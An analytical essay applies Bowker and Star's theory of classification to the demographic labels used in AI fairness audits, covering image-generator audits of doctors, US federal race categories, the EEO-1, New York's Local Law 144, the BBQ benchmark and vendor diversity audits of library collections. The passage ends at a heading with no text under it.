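# Bowker and Star's Theory of Classification Applied to Demographic Labels in AI Fairness Audits

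## What Bowker and Star mean by classification, and what a fairness audit labels

Geoffrey Bowker, a scholar of information infrastructure, and Susan Leigh Star, a sociologist, set out their theory of classification in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a book about the categories that people build into forms, software and filing systems. They wanted to know who makes these categories, who can change them, and what happens to people the categories fit badly. Most of the book consists of case studies of the international list of diseases, tuberculosis patients in sanatoria, race classification under apartheid, and nurses' attempt to classify their own work. None of the cases involves AI, but anyone who tests an AI system for fairness between groups must first sort people, or texts and pictures of people, into groups, which is the kind of work the book describes.

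### Classifications and standards

Bowker and Star define a classification system as "a set of boxes", literal or metaphorical, into which people put things to do some kind of work. An ideal system follows consistent principles for deciding what goes where, has mutually exclusive categories so that each thing fits in only one box, and is complete, with a box for everything in the area it covers. Bowker and Star found no working system that meets these requirements, and they doubt that any could.

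Bowker and Star's main example is the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the list that doctors and statisticians around the world use to record causes of illness and death. The edition they studied, the tenth, follows at least four principles at once. Some chapters group diseases by cause and others by part of the body, so tuberculosis of the lung is listed with the infections and most pneumonia with the respiratory diseases, although both are infections of the lung. Coders need a convention to decide where such diseases go. The list is also incomplete, because it is a "statistical" classification that leaves out diseases too rare to matter statistically. The label "not elsewhere classified" appears throughout the list, but never at the top level. The designers spread it thinly so that the uncertainty is not concentrated in one disease or region.

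Some critics say that the ICD is therefore a nomenclature, meaning an agreed list of names, rather than a classification. Bowker and Star count something as a classification system if people consistently call it one and treat it as one, because it then has the consequences of one. This broad definition matters here because the label lists in fairness audits would not pass the strict test either.

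A standard is a set of agreed rules for producing objects or texts. More than one community uses it, and it lasts over time. People adopt standards to make things work together at a distance. Legal bodies often enforce them, the best standard is not necessarily the one adopted, and an established one is slow and expensive to change. In an earlier paper, *How things (actor-net)work* (1996), Bowker and Star describe classifications as containers for descriptions and standards as procedures for doing things.

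The ICD is both a classification, because it has boxes, and a standard, because the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) have agreed to report in those boxes. A statistician in Geneva can therefore add up deaths that doctors certified in different countries. The ICD also shows the inertia of standards. According to WHO's *ICD-11 Implementation*, the organisation stopped maintaining the tenth edition in 2018 and brought the eleventh into effect in January 2022, yet countries may keep using the old one for as long as they need to, without penalty. By May 2026, WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026) counted 132 countries at some stage of the move. Conversion tables do not solve the problem of switching editions, because the old and new categories do not match exactly.

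Bowker and Star add that every successful standard imposes a classification system, but not every classification is a standard, because some are used only within one office. A research team that draws up five labels for a single paper has made a classification. If other teams adopt the same five to compare results, the list starts to become a standard, and a team that adds a sixth label loses some of that comparability.

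Bowker and Star write that "each standard and each category valorizes some point of view and silences another." They consider this inescapable and not inherently bad, but it is still an ethical choice, so they call it "not bad, but dangerous". For example, when a family attributes a death to spirit possession, an official using the ICD can record it as "non-existent disease". The statistics then include the death but not the family's account of it. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable in statistics. A 1927 manual on deaths with several simultaneous causes listed about 8,300 terms, which allowed 34 million combinations. Bowker and Star report that complete instructions would have filled 61 volumes of 1,000 pages, so somebody had to leave distinctions out. Since every scheme silences someone, critics need to show whom a particular scheme silences and with what consequences.

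### What a fairness audit measures

A fairness audit tests whether a dataset or a model treats or portrays groups of people differently.

A fairness audit may compare how well a system performs for each group. For example, an auditor of a speech recogniser might compare the share of words it gets wrong for women and for men. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a survey of such measures, lists precision (the share of a system's positive answers that are correct) among the usual scores. Where a system helps decide who gets a loan or a job, auditors also compare how often members of each group get one.

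The other is representation, meaning how often and in what way each group appears in the data or the outputs. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, describe three approaches. Some researchers look at totals and find, for example, that image searches link women to "smiling" and men to "engineers". Others judge whether single outputs are stereotyped or demeaning. Still others look for absences, such as a set of image labels with no option for non-binary people. Engelmann and Susser think representation has become the more pressing problem because a generative model will depict any group on request, while a credit model produces only a score. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for organising audits, assigns differences in outcomes to quantitative analysis with demographic data, but calls for qualitative reading and consultation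 with the community when the concern is a demeaning portrayal.

Let *n* be the number of items in a group and *N* the total number of items. A performance audit divides the errors in the group by *n* and compares the result across groups. A representation audit divides *n* by *N* and compares that share with a reference share. Both need *n*, which can't be counted until somebody has decided which groups exist and which items belong to them. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) argues that most fairness methods presuppose social groups, often formally encoded in the data, although people have long fought over the boundaries of those groups in politics and law.

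### One audit, step by step

Lee, Morcos and colleagues (2024), in *Demographic Representation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Images of Physicians*, tested whether five image generators accurately depict the demographics of American doctors by comparing their images with workforce figures. Those generators are long out of date, but the procedure is still relevant. Beldagli, Aydin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*, used a similar one on 4,400 pictures of anaesthetists and related staff, without the comparison to workforce figures.

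The first category Lee and colleagues chose was occupation. They gave each generator four prompts, such as "face of a doctor in the United States", and collected 50 images per prompt, for a total of 1,000. "Doctor" here includes every specialty. In *Generative AI in Medicine*, Sutera, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) prompted one of the same generators, DALL-E 2, for 19 specialties separately. Compared with the actual workforce, its images significantly underrepresented women in six specialties and overrepresented them in seven. An audit of "doctors" would have averaged those errors together.

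Lee and colleagues next chose their labels. For race and ethnicity they used White, Black, Asian (East and South Asian together), Latino, and "unable to determine or other". They developed this list from the labels of three existing collections of face images, one of which psychologists had built for experiments. For gender they used men and women. The race list fails to meet Bowker and Star's three ideals about as plainly as the ICD does. It mixes colour words with a continent and a region of descent. Its categories overlap, since a person can be both Black and Latino, a combination that Star notes is common in the Caribbean. It covers everyone only because it includes "unable to determine or other".

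Other teams used different racial and ethnic labels. Sutera and colleagues had no Latino label. Beldagli and colleagues recorded ethnicity as Caucasian or non-Caucasian, with skin tone on a separate scale. In *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, Choi, Chung and Sun (2026) audited pictures of critical care doctors. They merged their racial categories into White and non-White for the main analysis because some groups were too small to test, and they acknowledge that the merger hides differences between those groups.

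Auditors also have to decide which images can be classified. Lee and colleagues threw out images with partial or multiple faces and generated replacements. Hartley and Fisher (2025) dropped 25 of the 1,200 images in their British audit, *Seeing Is Believing?*, as unclassifiable, some because a surgical mask hid the features and others because the generator had drawn the head as a skull X-ray.

Then two raters labelled every image, and the group settled disagreements by consensus. Lee and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 for race and 0.88 for gender, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the share of images on which the raters agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance. These are good scores, but they show only that the two raters used the categories in the same way. Two raters who both tend to read light-skinned Latino faces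 as White will agree very well. Bowker and Star describe this problem as "the substitution of precision for validity", a phrase they borrow from Kirk and Kutchins, two critics of psychiatric diagnosis.

The rule for doubtful cases can matter as much as the list of categories. Sutera and colleagues required four medical residents to agree unanimously on a label, and otherwise labeled the picture "other or unknown". They labeled 3% of the radiologists and 46% of the psychiatrists this way, and Sutera and colleagues judged the race labels too uncertain for any statistical test. Lee and colleagues' raters put only 10 of their 1,000 images in the last category. The studies used different prompts, so the rule cannot account for all of this large difference.

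With the labels in place, the counting is quick. The reference figures come from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC).

| Label | Images, of 1,000 | Share of images | Share of US doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 820 | 82% | 63% |
| Black | 115 | 12% | 6% |
| Asian | 44 | 4% | 21% |
| Latino | 11 | 1% | 7% |
| Other | 10 | 1% | 3% |
| Men | 926 | 93% | 62% |
| Women | 74 | 7% | 38% |

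Lee and colleagues compared the columns with a chi-squared test, which assesses whether chance could plausibly produce gaps this large. In the simplest form of the test, the auditor subtracts the count the reference predicts for each label from the actual count, squares the difference, divides by the predicted count and adds up the results. For gender, the reference predicts about 377 women and 623 men, but the images had 74 and 926. The sum is roughly 390, far above the usual threshold of 3.84, so chance in drawing the images does not explain the gap. The test does not assess whether the labels were right.

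The reference column also reflects choices. Lee and colleagues removed doctors of unknown race from the AAMC data, and removed the "other" gender category to fit their two labels. Their race figures cover 886,030 doctors and their gender figures 985,825, which implies that about 100,000 doctors, a tenth of the total, had no recorded race. The White share of the profession would be 57% if none of these doctors were White and 67% if all of them were. The pictures, at 82%, are well above that range, so the missing data don't overturn the main finding, though they might have if the gap had been smaller.

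The choice of reference population is a bigger problem. Sutera and colleagues found that the pictures had too few women in six of 19 specialties when compared with practising doctors, but in 12 when compared with doctors still in training. Gandhi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*, distinguish fidelity to the current workforce from equity in representation, and show that the two can conflict. Men made up 69% of their generated eye doctors and 73% of real ones in the United States, which is a slight error by the first measure and a slight improvement by the second.

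Even an official statistic can hide differences between the groups it combines. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares generated pictures of cleaners, 8–20% of them women, with US labour figures, in which women make up 46%. But the 46% is an average of janitors and building cleaners, about 29% of whom are women, and maids and housekeepers, about 89% of whom are. The models' error is therefore moderate if "cleaner" means a janitor and very large if it means a hotel maid.

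The audits still have value, because labelling choices often do not change the verdict when the gap is large. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) found that two generators drew only men when asked for a doctor, and few relabellings would make that result look balanced. However, the direction of the bias varies between generators. Choi and colleagues found that DALL-E 3 made 78% of its adult critical care doctors women, against 27% in the workforce, while Midjourney made 9% of them women. Because the errors run in both directions, the details of the comparison deserve more attention than most of these papers give them.

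### Where a label comes from

A demographic label can come from self-description, where the person labelled supplies it; from ascription, where an observer assigns it; or from inference, where somebody makes a statistical guess from other data, such as a name or a photograph.

The doctor audits mix self-reported and perceived labels. According to Choi and colleagues, the AAMC's racial data are self-reported, while the labels on the images record what reviewers perceived. Generated faces have to be labelled by perception because there is nobody to ask, and Sutera and colleagues say that no gold standard exists. Death certificates pose a similar problem, since the dead cannot describe themselves. But an autopsy can show that the doctor was wrong, while a rater's label for a synthetic face can only be checked against another rater's.

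The mismatch could distort the results. Even if a generator reproduced the faces of real American doctors exactly, raters' labels would probably not match the AAMC's figures, because a doctor who ticks "Latino" on a form may look White to a stranger. Gandhi and colleagues' data allow a rough check, since their reviewers labelled 1,000 search-engine images by eye as well as 1,000 generated ones. They labelled the doctor as Latino in 0.6% of the search images and 1% of the generated ones, while the AAMC figure for US ophthalmologists is 5%. Search results are not a random sample of the profession, and Latino ophthalmologists may appear in them less often. Still, on this evidence an auditor should not attribute the whole shortfall to the generators.

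When an audit infers people's demographic labels, whoever built the inference tool chooses the categories. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (2021) compares five algorithms that guess race or ethnicity, and in one case gender. Four work from names, and the researchers checked them against North Carolina voter records. The fifth analyses faces. The researchers call the categories "problematic" and say they used them because the algorithms supported no others.

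Partnership on AI (2025), a non-profit body that issues guidance on demographic data, puts the right to self-identification first among its four principles. This principle covers who chooses a person's label, but not which labels the form offers or whether an auditor keeps the answer. The NHS England recruitment data that Hartley and Fisher used as their reference had entries for doctors who were non-binary, gave another gender or did not state one. Hartley and Fisher removed all three groups because they could sort the pictures only by visible masculine and feminine features, so the audit excluded some doctors who had stated their own gender.

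## How a few official categories became the standard audit labels

The race labels in Lee and colleagues' audit of doctor images closely resemble those on American government forms, and people who test hiring software and language models use similar lists. Bowker and Star's concepts of naturalisation and inertia help explain how one set of labels could spread so far and why people seldom replace it.

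### Naturalisation and inertia

Naturalisation happens when users of a category forget that someone made it and that it could have been different. In Bowker and Star's account, this happens within a community, so one group can take a category for granted while another is still fighting over it. Newcomers to a community find its categories odd, but members who use them every day stop noticing them. Bowker and Star call such categories "ordinarily invisible" and say they tend to become visible when they break down or people contest them.

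Inertia is the tendency of an established scheme to resist change because other things depend on it. Designers usually build on existing forms, software, laws and records, and inherit their limitations along with their strengths.

Inertia and naturalisation both keep a category in place, but inertia can occur without naturalisation. Bowker and Star cite the anthropologist Allan Young, who observed that psychiatrists increasingly use the language of the official manual of mental disorders with each other and with their accounting departments, although they frequently don't believe in its categories. Similarly, the researchers who tested race-guessing algorithms used categories they themselves criticised. Telling people where a category came from may help if they have forgotten, but it does little for people who already know and have no alternative.

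### Directive 15

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that oversees federal statistics, sets the race and ethnicity categories for US government data in Statistical Policy Directive 15. The first version, issued in 1977, had four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and treated Hispanic origin separately, as an ethnicity. OMB warned that the categories were not scientific or anthropological. Their purpose was, and still is, administrative. The directive's stated aim is to "ensure the comparability of race and ethnicity across Federal datasets" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15*, 2026).

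At first, each person could have only one recorded race. The Congressional Research Service reports that the rule for people of mixed race was to use the category that "most closely reflects the individual's recognition in his community", so the label depended on how other people saw them. In 1997 OMB allowed people to choose more than one race. It also gave Pacific Islanders their own category and made self-identification the preferred method, except where it is more practical for an observer to assign the label.

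The 1997 change was highly visible at the time. Bowker and Star recount that people who identified as multiracial marched on Washington with their families to demand the option, while many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed it as a "whitewash" that would blur distinctions important for policy. Bowker and Star put the cost of implementing it at several million dollars, which they considered a conservative estimate. People on both sides knew that officials had made the categories and could remake them.

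OMB began another review in 2022 and replaced the 1997 standards (OMB, 2024). Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) describes the main changes. A single question now covers race and ethnicity, with "Hispanic or Latino" and "Middle Eastern or North African" among the checkboxes. Agencies no longer have to count people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as White. OMB combined the questions mainly because many Latinos had been answering the old race question with "Some other race", which made the data too imprecise to help much in enforcing anti-discrimination law. Some researchers object that a combined question could blur race with ethnicity and distort the statistics on Afro-Latinos.

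Implementation of the revision has slowed. In September 2025, OMB (2025) confirmed that the new standards remained in effect but extended the deadline for agencies to bring their forms into line to 28 September 2029. It also extended the deadline for agencies to submit their plans for doing so, which OMB (2026) has since moved again, to 28 March 2027. According to Michigan Public, some agencies have already changed their surveys. However, in May 2026 the Census Bureau cited the latest extension when it dropped plans to revise its largest survey, the American Community Survey, in 2027. The Bureau's 2026 field test for the next census used the race and ethnicity questions from 2020.

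The next census may not ask about race, which the census has recorded since 1790. In September 2026 the Census Bureau (2026) proposed a rule to restrict demographic questions on the form, on the grounds that the count should be "colorblind". The proposal would not change the demographic questions on the American Community Survey, according to Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026). But that survey is not designed to count the population, and the census supplies the benchmark. The plan was still a proposal in mid-November, when Grossi's *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (2026) reported a warning from Paul Starr, coeditor of *The American Prospect*, that it could leave gaps in national statistics. Researchers need population counts by race to calculate birth, death and disease rates for each racial group and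 to check whether survey samples are representative.

An auditor who says a study uses "the federal categories" has to say which ones, because a job applicant of Lebanese descent is White under the 1997 standards and Middle Eastern or North African under the 2024 standards. The number of people affected by the change is also unclear. Meguerditchian (2026), in *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*, gives estimates for 2024 that range from 3.1 to 5.2 million, depending on how researchers use ancestry, race and other characteristics.

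### The employer form

The best-known use of these labels in American workplaces is older than the directive. In 1966 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, introduced an annual report, the EEO-1. EEOC (2026) traces its demographic categories to Standard Form 40, which an earlier presidential committee had used. Employers counted their workers by sex and then by four "minority groups": "Negro", "Oriental", "American Indian" and "Spanish American". For nearly a decade they recorded no race for anyone else, so white workers were included only in the remainder.

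The form still lists those four groups, though the wording has changed. By the late 1970s employers had to report a race for every worker, which they usually decided by looking at the person. The EEOC first announced in late 2005 that it preferred employees to identify themselves. In the same notice it added a category for two or more races, eight years after OMB had allowed people to choose more than one.

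Employers use the directive's definitions to fill in the EEO-1, according to JD Supra's *OMB Announced Finalized Overhaul to Federal Race & Ethnicity Data Collection Standards* (2024). But the EEOC arranges the categories differently, as the table shows.

| Scheme | Labels | More than one race |
|---|---|---|
| EEO-1, 1966 | Negro, Oriental, American Indian, Spanish American | No |
| Directive 15, 1977 | American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, White; Hispanic origin separate | No |
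| Directive 15, 1997 | American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, Black, Pacific Islander, White; Hispanic origin separate | Yes, any combination |
| EEO-1, after the 2005 notice | The five races of 1997, Hispanic or Latino, Two or More Races | One shared box, for non-Hispanic workers |
| Directive 15, 2024 | The five races of 1997, Hispanic or Latino, Middle Eastern or North African | Yes, any combination |

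On the EEO-1, a worker who is both Black and Latina counts only as Hispanic. In a survey that follows the 1997 directive, she appears in the totals for both groups. An auditor who compares a company's EEO-1 figures with such a survey could therefore find a gap in Black employment that comes partly from how the two forms count people.

Companies with at least 100 employees and federal contractors with at least 50 must file the form, according to Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*. According to Grossi, this kind of reporting covers roughly 50 million workers. In July 2026 the commissioners voted two to one to propose abolishing the form, and this was also still a proposal in mid-November.

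The EEOC argues that by requiring the reports, the government compels employers to classify people by race, which may be unconstitutional. It also argues that the reports may encourage stereotyping and may lead employers to discriminate against workers outside the "minority" groups to improve their figures. It says it does not need the data, because it can request an employer's records when it investigates a specific complaint. It supports this case with a history of the categories, including the years when employers counted only minorities. Bowker and Star wanted people to recover this kind of history so they could question who benefits from a category, but opponents of counting can use it just as well, as the EEOC does in its proposal.

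### New York's Local Law 144

New York City took its audit labels from the EEO-1. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The law uses the categories that employers must report under the federal EEO-1 regulation instead of its own list of races, and the EEOC now proposes to repeal that regulation. If the repeal goes ahead, New York will have to settle whether the old list still applies. Inertia normally protects a classification scheme that others have built on, but the city could lose its list through a federal decision in which it has no vote.

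The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a group has *n* applicants and the tool selects *s* of them, its selection rate is *s*/*n*. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a job:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 585 | 234 | 40% | 1.00 |
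| Black | 400 | 120 | 30% | 0.75 |
| Native American | 15 | 1 | 6.7% | 0.17 |

Under the 1978 federal guidelines on hiring tests, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, though this is a rule of thumb and the law sets no passing ratio. Both minority groups in the example have ratios below 0.8.

However, the city's rules allow an auditor to leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. In a pool of 1,000 the cut-off is 20 people, so the auditor may drop the 15 Native American applicants. The lowest ratio then rises from 0.17 to 0.75, and a tool that rarely selects Native Americans looks only moderately unequal. The auditor must justify the exclusion, and the summary must still give the group's number of applicants and selection rate. A reader could therefore recover the missing ratio by dividing 6.7% by 40%, but someone who compares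 tools by their lowest published ratio would miss it.

The usual argument for a cut-off is that ratios for small groups are unstable, and here one more successful Native American applicant would double the ratio to 0.33. But a small group can still provide evidence. If each of the 15 had a 40% chance of selection, like the White applicants, six would succeed on average, and the probability of one or none would be 0.6¹⁵ + 15 × 0.4 × 0.6¹⁴, or about 0.5%. An auditor would give readers more information by reporting the ratio with this probability than by omitting the ratio.

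The cut-off also seems to come from federal rules. Under the 1978 guidelines, employers were to check for adverse impact at least once a year in each group that made up 2% or more of the local labour force or of their own workforce. The threshold would also limit the effect of the 2024 revision in New York. Even at the top of Meguerditchian's range, people of Middle Eastern or North African origin are about 1.5% of the US population. If the city adopted the new category, an auditor could still leave them out of the ratios for any applicant pool where their share was similar.

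Compliance with the law has been poor, or at least hard to see. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) report that student investigators searched 391 employers' websites and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that applicants should receive. A missing report does not prove a violation, because employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law. In 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office reviewed the city's enforcement. The city department responsible had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Enforcement has so far given the labels less influence than the wording of the law would suggest, though they still determine the form of every audit that employers publish.

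### A benchmark for language models

Tests of language models also borrowed official categories, but more loosely. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2022) built *BBQ*, a set of questions for detecting social bias. A typical item describes two people from different groups and asks which one did something that fits a stereotype. In half of the items, the description doesn't contain the answer, so the model should reply that it cannot tell. A model that keeps choosing the stereotyped person gets a high bias score.

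Parrish and colleagues sorted the questions into nine dimensions, including race, religion, age and disability. They drew largely on the EEOC's list of characteristics protected by American employment law and added others, such as physical appearance. They followed the boxes of the EEO-1 less closely. Under race, for example, they included Middle Eastern people, for whom the EEO-1 has no box. Still, a list that Congress and the EEOC developed for disputes between American workers and employers now helps determine which biases developers look for in chatbots used around the world.

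Once developers have published scores on a benchmark, they have a reason to keep using it, because they can compare a new model's score with earlier ones. In May 2025, three years after BBQ appeared, Anthropic was still reporting BBQ results in the system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A developer may keep using a benchmark for this reason even when it knows that the benchmark's list of categories is narrow.

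### How researchers explain their labels

We can find out whether researchers notice that they are choosing categories by reading what they write about the choice. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) did this for FAccT, a leading conference on algorithmic fairness, in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*. They collected every paper from 2018 to 2020 with a term such as "fair", "bias" or "disparate" in its abstract. Of the 65 that dealt with race, they removed five extended abstracts because these had too little space to explain a choice of categories. Abdu then read the remaining 60 line by line and recorded how each treated race and which values its authors appealed to.

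The papers variously defined racial groups by legal protection, social status, appearance or identity, and some switched definitions within a single analysis. Such a switch can undermine a result. For example, a study might present racial bias as a matter of unequal social status but measure race by skin tone in photographs. It would then count a light-skinned person who faces discrimination because of a surname or neighbourhood as advantaged, even though its own definition places that person in the disadvantaged group.

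Few of the papers explicitly described how the racial categories were chosen, and even fewer justified the choice. The categories often echoed those of American law, as earlier critics had suspected, but Abdu and colleagues found that the values of academic computer science had just as much influence. They cite earlier work on machine learning that describes a preference for general and abstract methods over attention to context. A researcher with that preference may treat race as a variable with a few possible values, which a short official list provides. On this account, the habits of the field made it easy to adopt categories from American law without comment.

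This is the best direct evidence that fairness researchers have naturalised racial categories, and Abdu and colleagues say they chose the conference's first three years to see how categories "become naturalized" in a young field. But researchers may have left their choice of categories unexplained for different reasons. Some may have forgotten that the categories were a choice, while others may have known it but had only one dataset, already labelled, and thought this too obvious to mention. Abdu and colleagues suggest interviews to learn what researchers intended. They don't claim that their findings hold beyond their sample, which covers one conference and ends in 2020.

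The recent audits of doctor images seem somewhat better at explaining their labels. Lee and colleagues said where their race labels came from, and Choi and colleagues explained why they had merged groups and acknowledged the drawback. These few medical papers can't show that practice has improved in general, but they do show that an ordinary article has room to describe the choice of labels, and that authors who describe it may still use much the same ones. This suggests that the labels persist more through inertia than through forgetting.

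### The case for a shared standard

Some of this borrowing has a good reason, which is that audits are hard to compare unless they use the same categories. In the hiring example, suppose a second auditor merged the Native American applicants with the Black applicants. The combined group would have 415 people, of whom the tool selected 121, for an impact ratio of 0.73. The lowest ratio would then be 0.17 in the first report and 0.73 in the second, even though the software and the applicants were the same. An employer choosing between two products audited with different labels could not tell whether a difference in the ratios came from the software or from the labels. Abdu and colleagues cite earlier research in which scientists similarly said they adopted a racial classification because it was widely accepted, was stable, and let them compare studies.

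Legal enforcement also benefits from shared categories. According to Michigan Public, supporters of the census race question warn that without it the government would lose data for enforcing the Voting Rights Act and other protections against discrimination. In an American employment case, a worker who alleges that a hiring test has a discriminatory effect usually compares selection rates between groups that the law recognises. An audit that uses the same groups can serve as evidence with little conversion. An audit that uses the auditor's own categories might describe applicants better but be less useful to a court. The EEOC's current leadership replies that investigators can get what they need from an employer's records after someone complains. But an applicant rejected by software sees only one result, and may have no reason to complain until someone has compared the rates.

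These arguments support having a common list, but they do not show that the present list is the right one. They are also weaker for audits outside the United States or outside employment. For example, a research team testing how a chatbot portrays people in India gains little from using categories comparable to those in the EEO-1.

Auditors can also record more detail than the official list and keep much of the comparability. The 1997 standards set a minimum, and the Congressional Research Service notes that agencies could collect more detail. An auditor who records Middle Eastern applicants only as White cannot separate them later, but one who records them separately can add them to the White total when a comparison with older data requires it.

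## Labels set by vendors in diversity audits and training data

Anyone can read the definitions of the federal race categories and comment when OMB proposes to change them. Many other audit labels have no such process. Booksellers write labels for library books, and companies and research teams write them for the text that trains language models, usually without asking the people the labels describe. Bowker and Star's concept of filiation helps compare these cases because it concerns who controls a label once someone has attached it.

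### Filiation

Bowker and Star call the tie between a person and a category "filiation" and picture it as a thread (*fil* in French). Some threads are tight, such as age and gender, and some are loose, such as a place in a queue. Threads also differ in scope. Nearly everyone accepts the category "alive", while a job grade may mean nothing outside one company. Each person has many threads, which may run smoothly together or tangle.

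Bowker and Star consider control vital to the ethics and politics of these ties. They ask whether the person chose the tie or somebody else imposed it, who can remove it, and who controls the means of removing it. In their example, the IQ test, people at a distance from the test-takers design the measure, and critics have charged that this distant control makes the test biased by race and gender.

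Bowker and Star also ask whether a person's tie to a category can be reversed. A brand burned into the skin is the extreme case, but a public accusation can be almost as permanent. They mention Sam Sheppard, an American doctor accused of murdering his wife. A jury convicted him in 1954 and another acquitted him in 1966, yet his son spent decades trying to prove his innocence.

Who chooses a label and how easily it can be changed are separate questions. A job applicant who ticks "Black" on a form has chosen the label, but may be unable to remove it from a software firm's records if the employer passes the form on. A librarian may give a novel the wrong subject label without consulting anyone, then correct it the same afternoon.

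Bowker and Star allow the metaphor to cover things as well as people, which matters for theme labels. A label such as "Asian Interest" belongs to a book, but libraries use it to judge how well they represent Asian people. So it makes sense to ask who can change the book's label and whether the people whose representation it is used to judge had any say in it.

### Automated audits of library books

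A library can carry out a diversity audit to find out how well its books represent different groups. Librarians who do this by hand choose categories, sample the shelves, and look at covers, subject headings, reviews and authors' biographies. The children's section alone can take months. In 2021 two large American book distributors, Ingram and Baker & Taylor, began offering automated audits that cover a whole collection in days or weeks. OverDrive, which supplies e-books to most American public libraries, soon followed.

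In *Algorithms in the Stacks*, Walsh, Franklin Rey and colleagues (2025) studied how these products work and what librarians think of them. They surveyed 99 public library workers, interviewed 14, searched a database of government purchases, read the vendors' documents, and talked to the vendors' staff. As far as they knew, the audits did not use AI. The software looks books up in lists and applies fixed rules, so it is a simple case of the labeling that AI developers now do with models.

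The survey ran for a week in January 2025 and reached people through professional mailing lists. Of the 99 respondents, 67 said their library had conducted a diversity audit, and 40 of those had used a commercial one. Respondents volunteered, so these shares are probably too high for libraries in general. Walsh and colleagues cite *Library Journal* surveys in which the share of public libraries conducting audits rose from 5.5% in 2019 to 46% in 2022.

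### How a book gets its label

The vendor's software takes a list of the library's ISBNs, the numbers that identify editions of books, and looks up each one in the vendor's database. It then assigns categories based on the book's subject headings, which are standard labels for what a book is about, and on lists of titles that the vendor's staff or outside reviewers have chosen.

Subject headings come mainly from two schemes. The Library of Congress maintains one for library catalogues, and a publishing industry group maintains the other, BISAC, for selling books. Their labels for the same book often differ. Toni Morrison's *Beloved* has Library of Congress headings for slavery and African American women, but the BISAC codes that Walsh and colleagues found for it were only literary and popular fiction. The publisher's codes for Alison Bechdel's memoir *Fun Home* included LGBTQ+ comics, while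 the headings in Seattle's library catalogue covered only cartoonists, comics and Bechdel herself. OverDrive matches on BISAC codes and lists of prize-winners, so given these codes, it could find *Beloved* only through a prize list.

Walsh and colleagues compared the vendors' categories, which the table arranges by subject.

| Subject | Baker & Taylor | Ingram | OverDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | Asian & Pacific Islander | Asian Interest | Asian |
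| Black | Black | Black Interest | African American; African |
| Latino | Hispanic & Latino | Latine Interest | Hispanic & Latino |
| Indigenous | Indigenous | Indigenous Interest | Indigenous |
| Middle Eastern | Middle Eastern & North African | Middle Eastern Interest | Non-US Geography |
| Gender and sexuality | Sexuality & Gender | LGBTQIA+ Interest | LGBTQ+; Women |
| Disability | Disabilities & Neurodiversity | Neuro and Physical Diversity | Mental & Physical Differences |
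| Mental health | Mental and Emotional Health | Mental Health | Mental Health |
| Religion | Religion | Muslim Interest; Jewish Interest | Religion |
| General | Multicultural | Multicultural | Multicultural Studies |
| Social issues | Equity & Social Issues; Substance Abuse & Addictions | None | Immigration; Urban; Class; Alternative Family |

The lists combine groups of people, problems such as addiction, and kinds of places. None has a category for white people, who appear only in the remainder, as they did on the first EEO-1 form. Ingram's word "Interest" at least makes clear that the label concerns a theme. Baker & Taylor's "Black" could refer to the author, the characters or the subject. If an audit doesn't separate these, a library can't use it to learn whether it has too few Black authors or too few Black main characters.

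The vendors also differ in how much they disclose. OverDrive gives libraries the full list of about 500 BISAC subjects it counts. Ingram and Baker & Taylor do not publish their exact criteria, and one of Walsh and colleagues' interviewees described the result as "smoke and mirrors". However, a customer guide from collectionHQ (2022), the subsidiary that made Baker & Taylor's tool, lists five sources for the tool's labels: selection lists from the book-review magazine *Kirkus*, reviews by Baker & Taylor's librarians, both kinds of subject heading, and additions by libraries themselves. The tool shows which of these applied to each title, so a librarian can see that a book is on a *Kirkus* list but not why it is there.

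In *iCurate inClusive*, its audit report for Baker County Library District, Ingram placed 7,190 of the library's 46,727 items, or 15%, in at least one of 11 categories and called the rest "Other Items". The counts for the 11 categories add up to 8,387, so some items have more than one label. Ingram compares the 15% with an average of 14% for public libraries. That average is based on other libraries' collections, not on the county's population, so a library could match it and still have almost nothing for a group that is common in its own town but rare elsewhere.

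The overall percentage also depends on what the vendor decides to count. Arlington Public Schools' *Library Purchases Diversity Tags (Follett)* (2023) covers 132,207 items that the school system's library office bought from Follett, another distributor, in just under three years. Follett had given 45% of them at least one diversity tag. Recent school purchases differ from a public library's whole collection, but the vendors' tags differ too. Follett's include "Canadian Regions" and "Cultural Studies", the second of which accounts for 12,955 items. Arlington's library office notes that Follett set the criteria.

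### Labels that misfire

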